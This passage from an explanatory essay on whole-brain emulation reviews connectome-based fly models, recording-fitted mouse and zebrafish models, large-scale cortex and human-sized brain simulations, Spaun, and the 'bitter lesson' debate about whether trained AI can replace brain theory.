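Shiu has since moved to Eon Systems, the startup behind the announced fly emulation. The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used only partly covers the neurons that carry commands to the fly's legs and wings, so anyone who connects a model like theirs to a body has to add something that turns its output into steps. A well-designed walking program could make the virtual fly look lifelike even if the brain model did little more than choose a direction. Mineault's objection that nobody has uploaded a fly fits the published results, since the 2024 model doesn't learn, has no hunger or other internal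 state, and is inactive unless someone stimulates it. A convincing test would compare the virtual fly with real ones after silencing the same neurons in both.

### Training the missing numbers

Instead of giving all neurons the same properties, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, let a computer find them. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The two fly models got their numbers from different places:

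| | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 127,400, all spiking | 45,669, non-spiking, of 64 types |
| Wiring | Measured across the brain | Measured in small areas and repeated across the eye |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | Predicted from each neuron's likely transmitter | Taken from gene activity |
| Properties of each neuron | The same for all, from earlier studies | Trained separately for each cell type |
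| Strength of one synapse | One number for the whole brain | Trained for each pair of connected types |
| Free parameters | 1 | 734 |

Lappalainen and colleagues would have had to fit well over a million parameters, instead of 734, without the wiring diagram and the assumption that the circuit repeats across the eye.

The researchers didn't use any recordings of neural activity to find the fly model's parameters. They showed the model film clips and adjusted the parameters until a small additional network, the decoder, could work out from the simulated neurons' activity how things in the picture were moving. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, and motion is a change over time, so the fly model had to detect the motion itself.

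They then compared the model neurons with results from 26 published studies. Some cells in a fly's visual system respond when a spot gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Experiments had shown which change 32 of the cell types respond to. The best single model got 30 of these right, and the typical answer across many trained versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly picked out T4 and T5, the best-known motion-detecting cells, and predicted that the cells feeding into them don't respond to direction. The models made at least one clear mistake, about how Tm4 cells react to a flash.

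Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task to predict accurately. With the real wiring but random cell properties, it still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. Training didn't help much when the model had only a list of which cell types connect, without the connections between individual cells.

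Lappalainen and colleagues knew that this circuit detects motion, and they used that small piece of functional understanding, in the form of a training task, in place of thousands of measurements. They didn't need a theory of *how* it detects motion, because training produced a mechanism, one that largely agrees with what experimenters had worked out. A little understanding can therefore replace much more measurement than the simple trade-off suggests, but only where somebody can say what a circuit is for. People can do that for motion detection in the eye, but it would be much harder to write down the task of the human prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and many other things.

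Sometimes a circuit's wiring suggests what it does. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied the connections of six other types of cell in the fly's visual system and proposed that they detect the orientation of lines and edges, as part of a circuit for recognising shapes. He had no recordings to check this against when he published it, but he knew from decades of vision research what a circuit for edges might look like.

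### One wiring diagram, many behaviours

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model 50 times with the same wiring and the same task but different starting points. One type of cell, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in one group of the trained models, but it preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group with the direction reversed.

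A single fact from a real fly, that T4c prefers upward motion, is enough to rule out the models in the other two groups. The remaining models also match the real fly on two of the cells that feed into T4c, even though nobody used measurements of those cells to choose the models.

In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar published a theory of this problem in *Nature Neuroscience*. They gave two simulated networks identical connections but different cell properties, treated one as the brain, and trained the other to copy its activity. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, such theoretical work has found that a wiring diagram alone is often compatible with many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can be enough to determine which one is correct.

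A toy example shows how recording a few neurons can reveal the properties of others. Suppose that neuron A excites itself through a connection of strength 2 and also excites neuron B. At each step, A's activity is multiplied by 2 and by A's sensitivity, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. If the sensitivity is 0.4, the activity falls by 20 per cent at every step and dies away. If it is 0.6, the activity grows by 20 per cent at every step. The same wiring can therefore produce opposite behaviour. Someone who records only B can work out A's sensitivity from how B's input fades or grows, without measuring A.

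This works only because the map shows that B gets its input from A. It fails if A is silent during the recording, because recording B then provides no information about A. A few well-chosen recordings may therefore be enough to predict what a network does in one kind of situation, but not what it does when other neurons become active.

Reconstruction from wiring also works better when a network has few of its possible connections. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its wiring and its task. When the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the activity of the reconstructed neurons had a correlation of 0.85 with the originals. With 80 per cent, it was 0.38. If the modeller also had a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. Real brains have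 very few of their possible connections, which favours this method. But a brain is full of loops, and is a far harder case than a digit recogniser in which signals flow only forwards.

Experts can interpret the same wiring diagram differently. Some analyses of the fly connectome found a short path between almost any two neurons, which suggests that a signal could spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead finds small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another. It concludes that researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living flies to learn how far signals travel.

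### Models fitted to recordings alone

Researchers can also model neuronal activity without a wiring diagram. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to predict neuronal activity in the visual cortex of mice. The network's inputs were the video a mouse was watching and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

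Wang and colleagues trained the core, the largest part of the network, on more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the smaller parts to each new mouse. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the neurons. On videos the model hadn't seen, a typical neuron's score passed 0.65 in every new mouse after less than 30 minutes of recordings. A network trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. Squaring 0.65 gives about 0.42, so the model accounted for about 42 per cent of the predictable variation in activity.

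This is a coarse simulation built without a theory, much like the fitted networks that stand in for a single cell, except that it treats a large piece of cortex as one unit. Wang and colleagues tested it on stimuli absent from the training videos, including moving dots, flashing spots, patterned noise and drifting striped patches. The model did fairly well, scoring above 0.55 on the striped patches with 16 minutes of ordinary video from a new mouse. It also estimated which angle of line each neuron preferred, typically to within 4 degrees of the measured angle for the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences, and within 7 degrees for the top 43 per cent.

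The model had evidently learned something general about how mice see, including some anatomy. Wang and colleagues used the numbers that the model had fitted to each neuron to guess which of 11 anatomical types the neuron belonged to. They were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance.

But all these tests changed only the picture. The mouse was always awake, with its head fixed, watching a screen, and Wang and colleagues describe the model as limited to parts of the visual system under passive viewing. The results don't show whether the model would still work for a mouse that was hunting a cricket or had learned to fear one of the images.

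The model would, by design, fail a test that involved silencing neurons. Each model neuron adds up features from the shared core, whose units don't correspond to cells in the mouse. Deleting one model neuron therefore doesn't affect the others, whereas silencing a real neuron can change what its neighbours do. This makes the model a simulation but not an emulation, and researchers can't use it to answer the questions about damage and drugs that people often want brain models for. That may not matter to someone who only needs a machine that sees as well as a mouse, but they would still need to fit the rest of the brain, including regions whose input isn't simply what appears on a screen.

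*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets models the harder problem of predicting a whole brain's activity from its past activity. The team recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours. Zebrafish larvae are transparent and are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record almost every neuron at once. The fish's head stayed fixed while images moved around it, and the strength of its tail movements controlled how fast it seemed to swim. Each model receives either about 4 seconds or about 4 minutes of activity and must predict the next half-minute.

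In the first results, the models generally did better than simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron would stay at its recent average, but Lueckmann and colleagues saw room for improvement. The best predictions came from a network that worked on the raw three-dimensional video. Models that worked from separate traces for each neuron seemed to make little use of one neuron's activity in predicting another's. The benchmark also tests the models on unfamiliar conditions, by leaving one of the nine kinds of visual scene the fish experienced out of the training data.

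Two hours of nearly complete recording isn't enough to determine how strongly each neuron influences the others. The recording covers 71,721 neurons at 7,879 time steps, so it contains about 565 million numbers. But that many neurons could have more than 5 billion connections. A model that allowed any neuron to influence any other would have about nine unknown strengths for every number in the recording, and countless different sets of strengths would fit it equally well. Each step also lasts 0.9 seconds, nearly a thousand times as long as a spike, so the order in which neurons fired is mostly lost.

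A wiring diagram would rule out nearly all of those 5 billion connections. After the recording, the team imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and specialists are now correcting the map that software traced from the images. When they finish, the fish will be the first vertebrate with both a recording and a map of its whole brain. Researchers can then check whether wiring improves the forecasts, and by how much.

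### What can researchers measure today?

Zanichelli and colleagues say that recordings and wiring maps from the same animal are very rare, and that for larger brains, recording is harder than mapping. They say nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Calcium sensors can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but they show spikes only indirectly. Methods that measure voltage directly can follow tens of thousands of neurons.

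Schons estimates that a complete recording would need 200 measurements a second from every neuron, or 14 billion a second for a mouse and about 17 trillion for a person. Today's best optical methods measure a million cells 20 times a second, for a total of about 20 million measurements a second. That is 700 times too few for the mouse and 860,000 times too few for the person. Faster cameras won't be enough, because light doesn't reach deep into a large brain. Electrodes can reach deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through.

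Stimulating neurons one by one scales even worse. At the worm experiment's pace of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each neuron once would take 44 days for the fly brain and about 82,000 years for a human brain. Researchers could stimulate many cells at once, but they would then have to separate the effects of each cell.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 a neuron, a mouse's brain would still cost $7 billion and a human's $8.6 trillion. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that checking the software's tracing by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion on its own. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million.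 His estimate relies on three recent advances: a gel that swells brain tissue until its synapses are visible under ordinary microscopes, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that corrects tracing errors. Nobody has yet combined them to map a whole mouse brain, so his estimate is a forecast, and he hopes to see the project happen. Even at his price, about $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost more than $120 billion.

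The swelling method could also supply some of the molecular detail that ordinary maps leave out. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but very little about its receptors or nearby ion channels, whereas swollen tissue can keep labels for particular proteins. If researchers could predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and proteins, they wouldn't need to record it, but they can't yet do this reliably for any brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to lag behind maps for the foreseeable future, so modellers of large brains will need rules that connect structure to activity. Those rules are a form of component understanding, and the most practical place to learn them is in worms, flies and young fish, where researchers can measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same animal.

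## What has enough hardware achieved at the scale of a mammal's brain?

Since 2005, several teams have simulated networks the size of a mammal's cortex or whole brain, using averages and random numbers for whatever nobody had measured. The largest now have as many neurons as a human brain. If computing power could make up for everything we don't know about the brain, these networks should do something that looks like thinking.

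### Fifty days for one second

In October 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 10¹¹ spiking neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. By his own account, which a blog reproduces under the title *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, one second of activity took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors. That is about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

The network represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Izhikevich took the neurons' firing properties from recordings in mammals but used a rule to generate their connections. The cluster was too small to hold 10¹⁵ synapses in memory, so the program recomputed the connections whenever it needed them.

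Twenty-seven processors running at 3 gigahertz complete about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles in 50 days. If each cycle performed one operation, CerebroSim, at its sustained speed on LineShine, could do that many operations in about 15 seconds.

The model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, two of the regular waves that electrodes pick up from real brains, and clusters of its neurons moved between active and quiet states. The rhythms fit Sandberg and Bostrom's prediction that a good enough simulation would produce them even if its makers had no theory of them. But they are weak evidence that the model worked like a brain, since a games console's processor also produced brain-like rhythms when Jonas and Kording averaged its activity. One second is too short to show much else. Acamedia's *Large Brain Simulations* reports that the synapses couldn't change and describes the run as a benchmark for the resources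 a human-sized model needs.

The blog's author was more interested in the smallest and simplest brain that shows intelligence, and wanted to know which parts it needs, something that building a bigger network doesn't reveal.

Izhikevich's next model was much smaller, with about a million neurons. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) took the model's long-range connections from a scan of a human brain and its local circuits from the visual cortex of cats. Modellers of mammal brains often have to combine data from different species, because nobody has measured everything in any one species.

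### Mouse-sized, cat-sized, human-sized

Other teams used supercomputers. The figures below come from Sandberg and Bostrom, from a survey of earlier simulators in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), and from reports of the individual runs.

| Year | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Time to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 22 million, with six compartments each | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 seconds |
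| 2007 | 8 million (mouse-sized) | 50 billion | Blue Gene/L, 4,096 processors | 10 seconds, at a low firing rate |
| 2007 | 58 million (rat-sized) | 460 billion | Blue Gene/L | 65 seconds |
| 2009 | 1.6 billion (cat-sized) | 8.87 trillion | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | 643 seconds for every spike per second that the average neuron fires |
| 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia, 1.6 million processor cores | 1,542 seconds |
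| 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 processors | about 2,400 seconds |

Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that modellers usually choose the size of a network to fit the computer they have, which probably explains some of these numbers better than biology does. The 2012 network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 260 synapses per neuron instead of several thousand. "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain," IBM's researchers wrote in an abstract that KurzweilAI's *human-scale neural network simulation* quotes. Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer Used to Create Giant Neuronal Network Simulation* reported that the neurons in the 2013 network were connected at random, and that its makers wanted to test the limits of their software and of the K computer.

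The cat-sized simulation caused the most trouble. Berkeley Lab, which took part, called it "near real-time", but if the average neuron fired five times a second, one simulated second would have taken almost an hour. *Digital Twin Brain* gives the simulation 0.887 trillion synapses, a tenth of the figure in the original paper by Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009). The original figure looks right, because the simulation filled the machine's 144 terabytes of memory, which works out at a plausible 16 bytes per synapse.

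IBM's researchers had matched the number of neurons and synapses in a cat's cortex, using simple model neurons. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who was running a rival project, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the result was "a scam" and nowhere near a cat-scale simulation. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* printed the letter. Neither side had a model that could do anything a cat does, and the dispute was partly about the word "scale". Markram was building model neurons with hundreds of compartments, and he thought a simulation without that detail shouldn't be called cat-scale.

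### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram's rival project was Blue Brain, which the Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched in May 2005. Bostrom wrote in a postscript that October that it aimed to build an accurate copy of a neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, within two or three years. The column would have 10,000 detailed neurons and up to 100 million synapses, and would run in real time on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Simulating a whole brain was a later goal.

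Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which seems to be ten times too low. The computer used for the column could do 2.28 × 10⁹ operations a second for each neuron, and multiplying that by the 10¹¹ neurons he assumed elsewhere in the paper gives 2.3 × 10²⁰. This higher figure is more than 2,000 times his estimate for simulating simple neurons one by one, whereas he put the difference at two orders of magnitude.

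He also wrote that success would provide "hard evidence" of an upper limit on the computing power that human intelligence needs. It would if the project produced a working brain. But simulating one column that fires realistically doesn't show whether ten million of them, suitably connected, would be intelligent.

The team's main published result, in 2015, was a reconstruction of a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 30,000 cells and 36 million synapses, according to Hebrew University's *Towards a Digital Brain*. Each cell had about 500 compartments, and each compartment needed more than ten equations, so the computer had to solve well over 100 million equations at every step of the simulation.

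No wiring diagram of this tissue existed. The researchers placed digital copies of real neurons in a block at the densities that anatomists had measured, and looked for places where one cell's output fibre passed close to another's dendrites. They then kept enough of these contacts as synapses to match the averages seen in experiments. Markram and his colleagues defended this method by arguing that nobody could ever measure every connection, and that measurements of some would constrain the rest. The argument has some merit, because the shapes and positions of cells do rule out most connections, but they can't show which of the remaining ones an animal has strengthened by learning.

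The model reproduced many experimental findings, including the tissue's spontaneous activity, as Biomedical Picture of the Day noted. It also shifted sharply between synchronised and unsynchronised firing when the researchers changed the simulated level of calcium. Both are good signs that the parts were roughly right. But about half the inputs to a neuron in a cubic millimetre of cortex come from outside that volume, and the simulated piece was smaller still. It also had no senses or muscles, so the researchers could test only its firing.

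By then Markram had a much larger project. In 2009 he had told a TED audience that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, for a programme planned to cost about a billion euros over a decade. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With Big Science Ventures* describes its main approach as "bottom up", meaning that researchers would put as much detailed data as possible into a computer and see what emerged.

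In 2014 the neuroscientists Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget wrote an open letter criticizing how the project was run, and hundreds of others signed it. Many critics thought it far too early to build a whole brain when nobody knew which details mattered. A mediation committee then called for a total overhaul of the project's scientific goals, Nautilus reported. Markram lost control of the project, which turned increasingly to databases, software and computing services for other neuroscientists. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain in detail.

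The best defence of both projects is that trying to build a model exposes gaps in knowledge. According to an account of Blue Brain on Andy Ross's website, when the modellers didn't know how a part should behave, they went back to the laboratory and did experiments. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend alternating between modelling and measurement in this way. This defence supports modelling small pieces of tissue, but it does little to justify promising a human brain in ten years.

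### A mouse's cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex that divides each neuron into compartments, the kind of model Markram had wanted. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to GeekWire (2025), each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity takes no more than 32 seconds on Fugaku, Japan's fastest supercomputer. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, said that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time.

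Feng and colleagues give the run's estimated speed as 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's speed on the TOP500 benchmark. Over 32 seconds, that comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 26 billion for each neuron. If every neuron in a human brain needed as many, simulating one second of the brain's activity would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations. This figure is one of the few checks on the theoretical estimates that is based on an actual run, and it falls between Blue Brain's planned budget and the roadmap's 10²² for compartment models. The figure may be too high, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few dendrites. At CerebroSim's sustained speed, that many operations would take a little over a day.

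The neurons are less detailed than you might expect from the number of compartments. The team's software, Neulite, uses what the Allen Institute calls perisomatic models, according to Neulite's *Publication*. These have active ion channels only around the cell body, and their dendrites conduct voltage passively. Researchers fit them to reproduce how a particular cell fires, according to the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling*. The NMDA receptors that made a single pyramidal neuron so hard to imitate depend for much of their effect on activity in the dendrites, and it isn't clear how much of that activity a passive dendrite can reproduce.

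The wiring came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. These show how many fibres run from one region to another and which kinds of cell tend to connect, but not which individual cells are connected. The software therefore used rules to choose the individual connections.

The model shows the cortex at rest, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Arkhipov said it lacks synapses that change, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once, and detailed input from the senses. He said that all three need much more data than anyone has, and that running a brain model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He also thought a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit in Fugaku's memory. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating each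 second of brain activity would take about six hours.

### Two networks with 86 billion neurons

Two Chinese teams have simulated networks the size of a human brain, using simpler neurons. In 2024 Lu and colleagues described the Digital Brain in *Nature Computational Science*. It has up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and the largest version used 14,012 graphics processors. The team built it from one person's brain scans and adjusted its settings to make the simulated changes in blood oxygen match those in the scans. The match was close at rest. The model also responded to images in a visual task.

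The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had used scans of this kind to set up the model. A blood-oxygen signal also averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds, so many different networks could produce the same signal. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Digital Brain saves memory by not storing its synapses individually. This would make it hard for each synapse to learn independently.

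Their own program does store them. They used it to run a model of 32 areas of a macaque's cortex, mostly involved in vision, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors. They expect that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold a model with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To check that the macaque model was working properly, they compared its firing statistics with those from an earlier version of the same software, which is a sensible test of the program but doesn't show whether the model behaves like a real macaque's cortex.

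CerebroSim, published in September 2026, is the largest of the recent simulations, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Its neurons are integrate-and-fire units, and it used only 1.1 per cent of the peak arithmetic capacity of the 18,432 LineShine nodes it ran on.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is so low. The fast memory in each node can supply about 8 terabytes a second, or a trillion numbers of 8 bytes each. In that second the node's processors could perform about 120 trillion operations. To stay busy, they would have to use every number about 120 times. When a spike arrives, the program uses each synapse's strength only once, to add it to the receiving neuron's input. At one operation per number, the processors would reach 0.8 per cent of their peak. (The close agreement with 1.1 per cent is partly luck, since some numbers are already in faster memory on the chip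 and others arrive without being needed.)

The processors can also interfere with each other. Two spikes may reach the same neuron at the same moment, and if two threads of the program add to its input simultaneously, one addition can erase the other. Most simulators prevent this by making one thread wait. Feng and colleagues instead gave each thread its own neurons. Every thread reads the whole list of spikes but processes only those that reach its neurons, so the threads read more but don't have to wait for each other.

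The scans behind CerebroSim divide the brain into 19,968 small blocks. Feng and colleagues assumed that the number of neurons in each block is proportional to its volume of grey matter. They based the links between blocks on diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres. This imaging doesn't show synapses or the direction in which signals travel along a bundle. Inside each block, the program uses a standard circuit and draws the strengths and delays of its synapses at random.

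The 19,968 blocks have at most 400 million measured values for the connections between them, or one for every 250,000 synapses. Any finer detail in the network is invented. A network based on someone who had spent twenty years learning the piano might differ slightly from one based on an identical twin who hadn't, but it wouldn't contain the tunes the pianist had learned.

Feng and colleagues report that their test runs took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain activity this covered, so CerebroSim's speed can't be compared with real time. To show that it works, they plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from a part of the cortex that processes touch. In a version meant to represent epilepsy, the firing was more irregular and clustered than in the normal version. They didn't compare these differences with recordings from patients, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between simulations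 of this kind and brain scans. They hope the model will eventually help to test drugs, although its neurons have no ion channels for a drug to act on.

CerebroSim's synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because the biological evidence was "insufficient" to set the learning rules for a whole brain. LineShine had spare computing power, but that did not make up for the missing evidence.

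### Does any of this count against detailed simulation?

None of these networks has shown intelligence close to that of a human or a mouse. That doesn't refute the claim that a detailed enough model will behave like a brain, because the claim assumes that the parts and connections are right. If someone connected the 6502's transistors at random, the result wouldn't play Donkey Kong, but that failure wouldn't show that transistors are the wrong level of simulation.

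The failures are also hard to interpret, because random connections, fixed synapses, missing chemicals and the lack of a body would each be enough to explain why a network does nothing useful. Adding compartments to the model neurons fixes none of these problems. The runs therefore can't show whether point neurons are detailed enough for intelligence, the question both sides most want answered.

These simulations show that people can now have enough hardware to run a human-sized network of simple neurons without having a model of a human brain. Bostrom's 1998 estimates look better as a forecast of hardware than of what people would be able to do with it. He expected supercomputers to be able to simulate every neuron individually by about 2015 to 2024, and the Digital Brain appeared in 2024. He also guessed that the necessary neuroscience might be ready by 2012.

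In principle, computing power could still make up for the missing wiring if the network learned its own connections, as a growing child's brain partly does. That would take good learning rules, a simulated body and a lot of time. Fugaku simulated the mouse cortex 32 times slower than the brain runs, which is impressive for a demonstration lasting a few seconds, but at that speed ten years of experience would take 320 years. At the K computer's speed in 2013, it would take 24,000 years.

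### Spaun

Other modellers began with a theory of what the brain's circuits do. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an early example from 2007, in which Johansson and Lansner assumed that the cortex computes with minicolumns rather than single neurons. Their memory network had 1.6 million units and 200 billion connections, and it ran only 11 times slower than real time on 512 ordinary processors. Johansson and Lansner estimated that a macaque-sized cortex of this kind could run in real time on Blue Gene/L. Their theory would greatly reduce the computing needed to simulate a cortex, but only if the cortex does compute with minicolumns.

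The best-known model of this type is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (*Science*, 2012). It had 2.5 million spiking neurons, a simulated eye that saw small images of digits and symbols, and a simulated arm that wrote its answers. It could perform eight tasks, including copying handwritten digits, recalling lists, counting, learning which of several options brought the most reward, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. It switched between tasks according to what it saw, without anyone changing its connections.

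Eliasmith and colleagues decided in advance what each group of neurons should represent and what each connection between groups should calculate. Suppose one group's firing represents a number *x*, and the next group should represent *x*². Each neuron in the first group responds to *x* differently, so the software finds the weighted sum of their outputs that best approximates *x*² over the whole range. Those weights determine the strengths of the synapses. The same method works for lists of hundreds of numbers, which Spaun used to represent symbols and their positions in a sequence. Because each position made the stored list a little noisier, Spaun recalled the first and last items better than those in the middle, as people do.

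The K computer's random network had about 700 times as many neurons as Spaun, and CerebroSim has about 34,000 times as many. Spaun and CerebroSim use the same simple type of neuron, so the difference in what they can do doesn't come from the level of simulation. It comes from the connections, which Eliasmith and colleagues could calculate because they had a theory of what each one was for. Understanding replaced a wiring diagram here, at least as much as it replaced computing power. (Spaun wasn't even fast. A single second of its activity took hours on the computers of the time.)

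The theory may be wrong about the brain. Many different designs could perform those eight tasks, and the fact that Spaun makes the same kinds of mistakes as people is suggestive but not conclusive. Spaun also couldn't have taught itself a new kind of task, because its designers had supplied the structure for the eight it performed. A programmer who only wanted the tasks done could have written ordinary code for the same calculations, which would have needed far less computing power than simulating neurons.

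## Can trained AI systems do without a theory of the brain?

The companies that build today's leading AI systems have no theory comparable to the one Spaun is based on. They start with a network whose connection strengths are random and let a computer search for better ones. If this method can reach human-level intelligence, it is a third route besides detailed simulation and a theory of the brain.

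### Training as a search

Before training starts, people collect data and choose an architecture, which sets the number of units and how they connect. They also choose an objective, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The computer then adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce that number.

For a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next word of a text. Given the start of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability *p*, its error *L* is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61, and 0.25 gives 1.39. Calculus shows how much the error would change if any one parameter *θ* were slightly larger, and the program then adjusts every parameter at once:

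new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*θ*

The step size *η* is small, so each adjustment lowers the error only a little, and the program repeats the process over trillions of words. Each word takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a trillion parameters on ten trillion words takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and the program makes whatever led to a good result more probable.

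Building a language model does not require a brain scan or any knowledge of what a neuron does. The model is fitted to data, like the networks that imitate a single rat neuron, but it imitates a whole writer. It is therefore an extreme case of the exception to the trade-off, a very coarse model that people can build without a theory of what goes on inside the writer.

Someone still has to state the task, as with the fly model that learned to detect motion, and much of what a human brain does is hard to state as a task. Next-word prediction partly gets around this problem because many mental skills help with it. Being able to calculate, for example, helps in predicting the last line of a worked calculation.

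The data also come from people. Written text records the results of centuries of thinking, so training depends on what many brains have produced, even though it uses no theory of how they work.

Brute-force methods might succeed because their makers wouldn't need to fully understand what they were building. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom disliked them for that reason and preferred an approach based on mathematics, which would force programmers to know what they were doing.

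### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for relying on computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that for 70 years AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook theirs. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving with more computing power.

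The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they objected that people don't play that way. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat ones that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision once relied on features designed by researchers, such as edges, but later switched to features that networks learn.

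The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that image-recognition networks depend on convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A network that has learned to recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. People designed this feature, so the network didn't have to discover it. Brooks thought that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. He also objected that people need far fewer examples than networks do to learn the same things, and that chips were no longer improving as quickly.

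Sutton had already noted that vision networks still have convolution built in, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how much such design matters. The economist Brad DeLong accepts that general methods and more computing keep producing the best results. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025), he asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for this to continue. Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing the right words, but plenty of human work doesn't.

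Robotics has long looked like a possible boundary. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 had outperformed most specialised systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". Anthropic was describing its own product, but the result is the kind Sutton would have expected.

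Sutton's lesson counts against Spaun's method more than against neuroscience in general. He objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects. He wants researchers to build in only the methods a mind could use to discover such things. A theory of how the brain learns might supply such a method.

### Rerunning evolution

Biological evolution is an extreme case of search without understanding, since it produced the brain's architecture and learning rules with no designer. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two arguments that start from this fact. The first is that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely hard for engineers. The second is that people could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer.

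To estimate the computing power needed to rerun evolution, they first estimated how many neurons it would have to simulate. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, the total would be 10²⁴. They raised this to 10²⁵ to include other animals. They estimated that simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year of computing would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the neuron model.

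The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too low. Their simplest neuron model needs 1,000 FLOP/s, and they say that modelling groups of neurons would reduce this by at most another factor of 1,000, which leaves 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying by 10²⁵ neurons and a speed-up of 10⁹ gives 10³⁴ FLOP/s, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times LineShine's benchmark speed.

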